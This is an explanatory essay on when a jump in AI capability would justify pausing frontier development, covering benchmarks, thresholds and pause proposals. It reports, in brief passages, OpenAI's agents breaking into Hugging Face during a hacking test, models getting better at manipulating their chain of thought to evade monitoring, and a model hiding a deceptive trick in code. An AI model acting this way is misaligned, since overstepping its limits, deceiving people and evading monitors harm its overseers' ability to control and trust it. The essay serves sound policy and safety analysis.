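# When a Jump in AI Capability Justifies a Pause, and What a Pause Would Cost in Safety Researchers

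## What a pause would stop, and what counts as a capability jump

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, temporary halt to some stage of building or using more capable AI models. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time, and therefore affect the few companies that can afford to build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best-known call for a pause dates from 2023. Warnings became more urgent in the autumn of 2026, when people who had once thought the most extreme dangers were perhaps a decade away began to speak of the next few years (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

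Much of the dispute is over whether a sudden gain in capability justifies a pause. One proposed test is whether the new system has a plausible chance of escaping human control and could then do more damage than criminal and terrorist organisations already do. One argument against pausing early is that rapid progress draws technically trained people into safety research, the work of making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and a premature pause would waste this opportunity to recruit them. Weighing these arguments requires knowing what a pause would stop and what kind of gain would trigger it.

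### The stages of development and who can halt them

Developers build and release a frontier model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they train a network to predict text. This can take months and a large share of a data centre, and it gives the model most of its general knowledge. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they set the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The company's staff then use the model internally, often for the research that leads to its successor, before the company releases it to the public.

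Pausing one stage of AI development doesn't stop the others. A company that stops pretraining can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. If a company withholds a model from the public, its researchers still have access to it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. A ban on release also wouldn't prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill, according to an August report by the testing organisation METR.

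Who pauses matters as much. A single company can pause whenever it chooses, but its decision doesn't bind anyone else, and unless it is willing to fall behind, it can pause only for about as long as its lead over the next developer. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were unilateral and covered only parts of their training and testing. Several companies can pause for longer by agreement, provided each believes the others are complying. A government can compel every developer on its territory to pause, including unwilling ones, but stopping developers abroad requires an agreement among several governments. Enforcing it would probably rely on advanced chips, which are scarce and easier to count than ideas.

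Some stages are also much easier to police than others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, and inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that a large pretraining run needs. Internal use leaves little outward trace, so a government that wanted to stop it would need people inside the company.

### Trigger, length and resumption

Every proposal has to settle what sets the pause off, how long it lasts and what must be true before work resumes.

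Discussions of a pause usually start with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on making existing systems safer and more reliable would continue, and the laboratories would use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. The letter sets a minimum length for the pause but contains no measure of "more powerful", so a developer could not tell from it whether a smaller but better-trained model was covered. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not specify how anyone would verify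 it. They also did not specify what should happen if the six months ended before the protocols were finished.

Later proposals tend to drop the fixed length and keep a condition. The statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, called for a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and security are in a much better state, as thezvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

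A pause of fixed length ends on its date whether or not anyone has learned to control the models. Meanwhile, computing power and methods accumulate, and this overhang can allow a sudden gain in capability once work resumes. A pause that ends only when a condition is met avoids the arbitrary date, but somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, and if nobody can agree that it has, the pause never ends. Anyone who wants to wait for a capability jump before pausing also has to define what counts as one. The 2023 signatories didn't need such a trigger because they wanted to stop at once.

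### Two senses of a jump

The phrase has two meanings, and people often slide between them. A jump can be a gain well above the recent trend. If a score rises from S₀ to S₁ over a time T, and the recent trend is r points a year, the surprise is

(S₁ − S₀) − r × T

and a jump in this sense is a surprise too large to put down to the ordinary unevenness of progress.

A jump can also mean crossing a threshold that someone defined in advance as dangerous. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger because better methods get more out of the same computing. A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size, much as aviation regulators set an acceptable rate of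 catastrophic failure per flight hour, but nobody yet has the accident data to estimate this for AI. A capability threshold is a particular skill, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. An outcome threshold specifies an intolerable result, and the developer tests whether the model would uniquely enable some route to it. Company frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds. Crossing one does not necessarily lead to a pause, since a framework may call for closer inspection or stronger safeguards instead.

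A model can meet one definition of a jump without meeting the other. It can improve at puzzles much faster than the trend without endangering anyone, or stay on trend and still become capable of helping someone make a weapon. The argument for watching the trend anyway is that it may provide early warning of a skill for which nobody wrote a threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra by three measures

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has since released version 6.2, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*, but the earlier model is a good test case because the available measures give sharply different results for it.

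Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record was about 162 in April 2026. Epoch first put Astra at 167, and Lee puts it at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Five months at those rates should add about six or seven points. Astra added four or five, which is close to the expected gain and, if anything, slightly below it.

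The average combines uneven scores. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index but 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone mainly worried about AI systems that write their own successors might care more about the software engineering score.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 were very different. The ARC Prize Foundation built this benchmark from small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Less than six months later Astra scored 62.7%, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls the model a "noticeable step-function change". OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the same foundation calling Astra a "meaningful step change". Both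 descriptions come from one organisation and are based mainly on one benchmark.

The size of this jump depends on the test conditions. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With it, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other companies' models, because they are tested with the same harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra reached 99.9% with that harness.

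Part of the gain came before Astra. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's results page for that model. Percentages also exaggerate change in the middle of the scale, where a small improvement in underlying skill can turn many near-failures into successes at once. A common correction is to convert the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. On that scale, the step from March to July is about 4.5 units and the step from July to September is about 1.4. The conversion is rough, because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how few actions the player uses and because a score near zero is an unreliable baseline, but it suggests that the larger jump came before Astra.

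OpenAI announced on 1 September, in a post titled *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability under its own safety framework. Astra's record against Epoch's trend and on ARC-AGI-3 did not affect that judgement. A rule that tied a pause to Epoch's trend would not have stopped Astra, one tied to ARC-AGI-3 would have stopped some developer by July, and one tied to the Critical level would have triggered a pause in September.

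### Why METR's time horizon cannot settle it

Since 2025 many people have looked to one chart for a verdict on cases like this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and b sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. On the original plot it doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A jump would show up as a doubling that came early.

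In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which could fit a model exactly on trend or one far above it. In September, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested its capabilities with five selected tasks over ten business days.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes far longer tasks, and the exponential trend continues on those where a program can check the answer. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The longer tasks let METR measure the most capable models again on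 work that a program can check. For work that calls for judgement, such as choosing what to investigate next, which may matter most to AI research, Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Time horizons are also an uneven scale for measuring capability jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the past trend came from these easier gains, so a new model that only keeps up with the trend may be a larger advance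 than the earlier models that set it.

AI also performs worse on real research tasks than on test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time: about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates made by converting Epoch's index to METR's scale are 41 and 33 times higher. OpenAI's own update, *Research acceleration*, reports better results, though still far from 16 hours. Between March and October 2026, its models' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Part of this large gain may come from a change in the tasks, since the iXBT article relays OpenAI's caution that staff may have altered the tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

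### When the trend itself changes

A surprising result can be a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old rate, or the first sign that progress has sped up. For months nobody could tell which Claude Mythos Preview was. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautioned that it was one data point, and that it perhaps came from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

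Newer evidence favours a faster rate, at least at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate. On Anthropic's own index, the figure is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence for a faster rate depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could still argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and that the rate otherwise stayed the same.

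Outsiders cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that much of the company's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and Epoch's index, which tracks the best model from any company, shows nothing close to a doubling.

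If the faster rate is real, a pause trigger based on the trend can stop working when the trend is recalculated. Suppose a rule calls for a pause whenever an index gains five points more than expected in six months. At 15 points a year, the expected gain is 7.5 points. If the rate of progress doubles, the index gains 15 points in six months, 7.5 more than expected, and the rule calls for a pause. But if developers ignore the rule or the regulator is slow, and someone recalculates the trend from the latest data a year later, the expected gain becomes 15 points. The rule then permits the same rate of progress that triggered it. A trend trigger therefore needs a fixed baseline, which means agreeing on what counts as normal and not updating it.

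It also needs a measure that every company will publish. thezvi reports that in November OpenAI proposed using its models' perplexity in pretraining, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies could compare perplexity over time without waiting for harder tests. But it measures only pretraining, so a jump that came from reinforcement learning could leave it unchanged.

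## The case for pausing now

People who want to stop frontier development immediately don't need to measure a capability jump, because they think the danger is already large enough to justify stopping. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that because nobody knows when AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe, we should act as if the shortest deadline were the true one, a position it takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The group accepts that pausing too early would forgo some of the benefits of AI, but thinks the risk outweighs them.

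Russell's rule ignores how unlikely the shortest deadline may be, so it will mostly persuade people who already think an early pause would sacrifice little. One reason to think so comes from an interview summarised by Tom Reed. The interviewee argues that people are still far from making full use of existing models, and could spend years learning to use them better even if all new training stopped.

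### Four reasons for waiting

Many people who favour a pause in principle want it to come later. In *AI pause* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about the future of the field, lists four reasons for waiting and answers each one. Her answers are brief, and she offers little evidence for them. She claims only that they are at least as likely to be true as the reasons for waiting.

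The first reason to wait is that a pause at the last possible moment would give researchers the most capable models to help with safety work. Grace replies that nobody can stop at a chosen instant, and that models will keep improving while people arrange the pause. Some readers disagreed, pointing to the controls the US government had recently placed on Anthropic's model Fable. One thought that ordering the large American companies to stop would achieve about 80% of a pause, and that officials could work out the details later. But restricting access to a finished model is easier than stopping work on the next one, and an international pause would take much longer. Another reader expected governments to need at least two rounds of negotiation and then to choose a starting date two years away. Grace's answer is therefore much stronger for an international pause than for an American one.

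Others want to wait because they think society's willingness to pause is limited, perhaps to a few months, and should be saved for when it matters most. Grace thinks that pausing once would increase this willingness. One reader objected that the limited supply people talk about is usually a developer's lead over its rivals. A company that pauses alone can't use the same months of lead again. If every developer stops together, none of them loses its lead, and only the question of political willingness remains.

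The third worry is a public backlash if a pause causes economic harm and no danger appears. Grace believes that the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless to stop it, and that seeing institutions stop it would encourage people to demand more. A reader doubted that the public dislikes AI, since AI apps have topped the app charts for years. Popular apps are weak evidence, because people can use a product and still want the government to restrain its maker. Public hostility could also be a reason to wait. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, favours an immediate pause but concedes that people will dislike AI much more if it starts taking their jobs, which might make a later pause easier to achieve.

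The last objection is that the models aren't dangerous yet. Grace answers that some of them seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that waiting until everyone is confident of the danger means starting very late. Her answer is stronger now than when she wrote it, because the public has since learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has not called for a complete halt, distinguishes today's models from those of 2023. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he said the 2023 models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

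### Setting the limit below the danger

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make Grace's point about uncertainty more fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They argue that nobody can reliably predict how much training produces a dangerous model. A limit on training that is too low would block some useful technology, but one that is too high could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, so they conclude that governments should set the limit conservatively.

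Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is below the level of models that companies have already released. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

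Stopping early also makes the rules simpler. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and that would require more invasive inspection.

A limit on computing power doesn't stay conservative by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a run at the limit would therefore achieve as much as a run of

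10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

achieves today. It would match a run on DeepSeek-R1's scale when 3ᵗ = 4, which takes about 15 months. A single invention can also bring a large gain at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. For this reason Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, although they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

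Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a limit of 10²⁴ over one ten times higher or lower, and Scher and colleagues leave the figure open to negotiation. *AI breakout time*, an essay published on the discussion forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes that governments set the limit low enough that a well-funded group breaking the rules would still need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

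The limit may need to be well below the dangerous level, because capable models speed up the building of their successors. Suppose a group needs 12 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous model, and 6 months to cover the rest. If inspectors need a year to discover the group and stop it, a limit at 80% is too high, even though a model at that level harms nobody. A limit at 60% gives them 18 months.

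According to the essay, at current rates AI systems may be only one or two years from building their own successors without human help. On that estimate, even the best models of September 2026 leave too little time. The essay suggests destroying the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, though tighter limits on chips could provide some of the same time. The suggestion depends on the estimate, which the essay presents as a personal belief. Someone who thought dangerous AI was ten years away could accept the same rule and let development continue for several more years.

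*Stop AI now*, also on LessWrong, makes a different objection to waiting for a particular skill. It criticises the focus on obvious dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. A weak chess player facing a much better one can predict the defeat but not the moves that will cause it. Similarly, people may be unable to list in advance the capabilities that would make an AI system dangerous. If that is right, no list of thresholds can be complete, but it doesn't follow that current models are anywhere near capable of defeating humanity.

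### The run-up to an agreed pause

Supporters of an immediate pause made a further argument on LessWrong that September. If companies agree to stop later, each has a reason to get as far as it can before then. It might borrow against future earnings, hire more people and buy more chips than it otherwise would.

The strength of the incentive to sprint before a pause depends on what the agreement freezes. If every company must stay at its own level during the pause, a company that is ahead when the pause begins keeps its lead, so each has reason to sprint. Sprinting gains a company less if those behind may catch up with the leader. If a capability threshold triggered the pause instead of a date, a company could delay the pause by making its model look weaker on the test.

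The time between agreeing to a pause and starting it also matters, because companies could speed up their work before it begins. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so it would normally rise another 28 points before a pause that starts in two years. If the agreement led companies to improve their models a quarter faster, the index would rise seven points more, equal to half a year's progress at the current rate. With two months' notice, the same speedup would add about half a point.

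Even a pause that begins "now" needs some notice, because companies need time to wind down their training runs. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested naming a date about two weeks away. If companies promise only to stop as soon as possible, each can delay, and nobody can tell which are acting in good faith.

Another participant doubted that the companies could sprint despite public pressure and divisions among their own staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) offers some evidence of such divisions, reporting that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international means of slowing development. The companies are also racing already, so an agreement might not make them go much faster.

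Dickens thinks a later pause would be harder even without a sprint. He is answering people who want to wait for human-level AI, which he defines as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. He argues that stopping then would mean giving up far more money, and that lobbyists would fight harder to prevent it. PauseAI also expects lobbying spending to grow. Dickens adds that if one person with a capable model can do work that once took a team of researchers, governments will find secret research harder to catch, though this matters only for a pause that somebody enforces on others.

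Another of Dickens's arguments is mainly about a company acting alone. Such a company might plan to stay ahead and then use up its lead on safety work at the last minute. At that point, stopping would mean a certain loss of profit, while the danger of continuing would still be uncertain. Dickens doubts that the company's leaders could judge the risk rationally under that pressure.

One recent case goes slightly against the argument from money. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Having new shareholders evidently didn't prevent a short delay, but a six-week delay is weak evidence that a company would give up profits for years.

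The two camps may differ less in practice than they seem to. Dickens notes that by the time governments have the support and rules they need for a pause, AI may already have reached human level. Someone who wants a pause in two years and someone who wants one immediately might both have to start campaigning today.

### Whether a first pause makes a second easier

Grace's case depends heavily on the claim that pausing once would greatly increase the chance of pausing again. She thinks many people withhold support because a pause seems impossible, and that pausing once would show it can be done. A first pause would also provide procedures that had been tested before the stakes were highest.

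A respondent on her newsletter accepts only part of this. The respondent thinks the main obstacle is that few people expect AI to become dangerous soon, and that this obstacle is now weakening by itself. The respondent also points out that the means to pause are useful even if nobody has used them. Governments could work out now how to verify a pause and still wait to start one, and the respondent would wait for more than a year. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi defends the employees' petition for similar reasons, as preparation for futures in which people may need to slow development.

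Other readers tested Grace's claim against covid. One doubted that countries are better prepared for a pandemic than they were in 2020, because many people now judge the restrictions harshly and opponents of the restrictions have had years to organise. Others replied that governments can reuse the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced vaccines unusually quickly. They also expected people to resent an AI pause less, since it would barely affect most people's daily lives, and thought the danger would be more obvious at a second pause than at the first. The first reader agreed that science had benefited from the pandemic but thought public attitudes had got worse.

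These were impressions, and nobody in the exchange offered data. Still, the comparison helps separate the ability to pause from the willingness to pause. A register of chips or a trained body of inspectors would remain useful after a first pause if somebody kept funding it. Willingness would depend on whether people thought the first pause had been worth it. They could be less likely to think so of an early AI pause than of the covid restrictions, because people were visibly dying when governments imposed those restrictions.

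Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, has this worry about pausing today. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from a pause shortly after GPT-4, and that a pause with nothing to show for it could make the next one less likely. He also accepts that an early pause might make a later one more likely. The disagreement is easier to see with a little algebra. Let E be the benefit of pausing now and L the benefit of pausing later. Let p be the chance of getting the later pause if there is none now, and q the chance if there is. Pausing now is better when

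E + qL > pL, or p − q < E/L

Davidson has suggested that an international pause might plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can help with the problems people need to solve as it would now. E/L is then 0.1, and the early pause is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a later one by more than ten percentage points. If society will only ever get one pause, q is zero, and pausing now is right only if the later pause would otherwise have had less than a 10% chance of happening. If Grace is right, q is larger than p, and the early pause is worthwhile however small its own benefit. This calculation leaves out the economic cost of pausing and assumes that a later pause would be equally useful whether or not there had been an early one.

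That assumption may undervalue an early pause. Someone who replied to Davidson argued that AI training favours skills with quick, checkable feedback, and so may leave models poor at philosophy and long-term strategy. Developers could use a first pause to correct this, and the models they built afterwards would be more helpful during a second pause.

A pause by one country is more likely to discredit the idea of pausing than an international one. If American companies stopped while the danger still seemed low and Chinese companies caught up, opponents of a second pause would have an obvious example to cite. They would not have that example if an international pause held, though they could still complain that it had achieved nothing.

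### What would stop, and who would stop

Some readers found it hard to assess Grace's case because she doesn't say what "pause" means. It could mean a ban on training runs above a certain size, a halt to new data centres, or a rule against building models that score higher on some test. One reader defended her by asking whether people have a good reason not to start today whatever kind of pause they would support later. That is a fair challenge to anyone with a particular pause in mind, but it doesn't define a pause that a government could write into law.

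*Pause For Thought* describes the same difficulty in a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was. Many of them had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, yet the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. One reason was that most people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next large training run anyway, so a six-month ban on training might have stopped nothing.

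Anthropic's delay was a more definite pause, limited to one company and one stage. UA.News reports that smaller research continued. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model, so this is a small example of pausing without waiting for something to go wrong.

Scher and colleagues want a far broader pause that covers every country, because they expect developers outside a narrower one to catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they propose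 starting with measures that build confidence and transparency between governments and adding the restrictions on training later.

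## The case for pausing when a set threshold is crossed

Supporters of a conditional pause want developers to keep working until someone finds evidence of danger of a kind that developers or regulators specified in advance. They accept that a frontier model could become too dangerous to develop, and they would rather write down now what should make everyone stop than argue about it when a new model appears and a great deal of money depends on the answer.

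### A test with three conditions

Under one such test, development stops if three conditions hold: the model has a plausible chance of escaping its developers' control, it could do more damage after escaping than rogue human organisations already do, and the safeguards that would prevent this are not ready.

This test rules out many of the pauses that people have asked for. Companies would not pause over a model that could cause enormous harm but had no realistic way of acting outside its limits, though they might restrict who can use it. Nor would they pause over a model that could get outside its limits but then do no more harm than an ordinary gang of fraudsters, whom banks and the police already deal with. The test also doesn't cover misuse, such as a model teaching a terrorist to make a weapon, because the model hasn't escaped human control. A government that adopted the test would need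 other rules for that danger.

At least one senior figure in the industry thinks safeguards are falling behind. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI tries to catch malicious behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out step by step. According to SiliconANGLE, Pachocki said this was becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, which is less than a pause. Someone who agrees with him about safeguards could still doubt that current models are likely to escape, or that they would do much damage if they did.

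### Aaronson's measure

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), he asked the signatories why they had chosen six months, how they would know when it was safe to resume, and whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press. He thought the most pessimistic camp, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, had consistent answers: six months is far too short, and work can resume once people understand AI well enough to explain mathematically why it will do nothing bad. But he couldn't fill in the steps between one more training run and everyone dying.

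When the podcaster Daniel Filan asked what would change his mind, Aaronson described a measure with several properties. More intelligent systems, and more intelligent people, would have to score noticeably higher on it. People would have to be able to recognise answers better than any human could produce. Someone would also have to decide beforehand which scores were dangerous, on the grounds that a system that intelligent could probably work out how to plot against us. Researchers could then plot the scores of successive models against the scale of their training and continue the curve. If s(x) is the score the curve predicts for a model of scale x, and s* is the bottom of the danger zone, developers should stop before building that model when

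s(x) ≥ s*

They would be acting on evidence from models that were still safe. Aaronson thought anyone in business, government or science could follow this argument, and said it could move him to join the pessimists.

Such a rule has to specify the method of extrapolation along with the threshold, because different methods can lead to opposite decisions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate this, although they come from different companies' models and track progress over time instead of training scale. The best scores in March and July 2026 were about 0.5% and 30.2%. A straight line through them predicts about 40% for early September, while a straight line through their log-odds predicts roughly 65%. Astra actually scored 62.7%. If the danger zone had started at 50%, a developer using the first method would have gone ahead and one using the second would have stopped.

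The method also fails if a dangerous capability appears abruptly. Aaronson acknowledged that models sometimes suddenly gain an ability at a certain scale. If that happened with a catastrophic capability, he said, he would mourn for civilisation, but preventing it would have meant halting technology without a reason others could see. He doubted the rest of the world would have agreed. People who want to pause now could accept all of this and still draw the opposite conclusion, because the difficulty of persuading the world doesn't make an abrupt change less likely.

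Aaronson expected deception, at least, to develop gradually. He said that when someone asked a GPT model for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, the model hid the trick behind a condition called "not five", which was true when the number was five. He put its ability to deceive at about the level of a preschooler and thought researchers would see many models that lie badly before they saw one that lies well.

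### Open mathematical problems as an alarm

Aaronson's best candidate for the measure was unsolved mathematics, such as the problems for which Paul Erdős offered prizes, the Riemann hypothesis, and the P versus NP problem in computer science. Mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found. But he noted that computers have been superhuman at chess for a quarter of a century and nobody considers them dangerous for that reason. He thought mathematics might be "a little bit closer" to a skill that should worry people, and he also mentioned tests of hacking and deception.

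AI has since become far better at mathematics. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, so this wasn't quite what Aaronson had in mind. A closer match came in October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

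Mathematics therefore had one of the properties Aaronson wanted. People could keep checking the answers as the models improved, especially where a computer could verify the proof. But it didn't work as an alarm, because no company or government had said how many open problems a model could solve before its developer had to stop. It is hard to see how they would have chosen the number, since a correct proof is good evidence that a system can find proofs but much weaker evidence that it could escape from a data centre.

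Hacking tests are more directly related to the danger, since a system might have to break through security to escape. OpenAI had defined a Critical level for hacking ability before it placed Astra at that level. Of the measures Aaronson mentioned, hacking ability came closest to setting off an alarm in 2026.

He also named a warning sign that doesn't depend on a scale. He would be more frightened the first time an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself across the internet or covered its tracks, and he expected the whole debate to change when that happened. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly fits this description, although OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill at the time.

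### Harm as an alarm

Some of Aaronson's other alarms were more ordinary, such as the first use of chatbots to cheat in schoolwork and the first suicide of a depressed person after talking to one. Both had happened by the time he wrote a second post on the subject. In *AI safety*, he added several more alarms, including a child's death after the parents followed a chatbot's wrong medical advice and a terrorist attack with weapons that a chatbot had helped to make.

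He wanted people to agree on a response to each event before it happened. They could also forecast these events. If progress from GPT-1 to GPT-n suggested that the next model could do something they had already declared unacceptable, they would have a clear case for delaying its release. Testers could look for the same behaviour in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, before the public had access. Aaronson and Filan discussed stopping development, which is a bigger step than delaying a release.

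Aaronson's readers found weaknesses in the list. Seth Finkelstein replaced the chatbots with email and internet searches and asked what people should have done about fraud, hacking and propaganda then. Roger Schlafly recalled that people once expected the first death caused by a self-driving car to end the whole project, and said that nobody cared any more. Commenting on an earlier post by Aaronson, Alexis Hunt predicted that AI would cause few tragedies that anyone could properly attribute to it, but a great deal of harm visible in statistics.

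Aaronson himself told Filan that when hundreds of millions of people use a product, almost any event one can name will probably happen to somebody. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance every month of being involved in some particular disaster. The probability of at least one such disaster within a year is

1 − e^(−1.2)

or about 70%. With ten times as many users it is almost certain, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous to any one of them. An alarm that goes off at the first case therefore partly measures popularity. For common harms, a rate, such as deaths per million users, would be more informative. Neither helps with a catastrophe so large that the first case is already too many.

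### Tripwires

For a catastrophe of that size, the threshold has to be a capability that a model acquires before anyone is harmed. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such capabilities tripwires. Once a model has one, its developer must have specified protections in place, and must if necessary delay release or further development until they are.

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for choosing tripwires. There should be a plausible account of how wide use of a model with the capability, without special precautions, would add to the risks society already faces. The danger should be hard to reduce, because if a fix is easy, developers can apply it as soon as the risk looks somewhat plausible, without waiting for a tripwire. The potential damage should be very high. The capability should be described exactly enough to guide the design of a test, and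 models should be able to reach it fairly soon.

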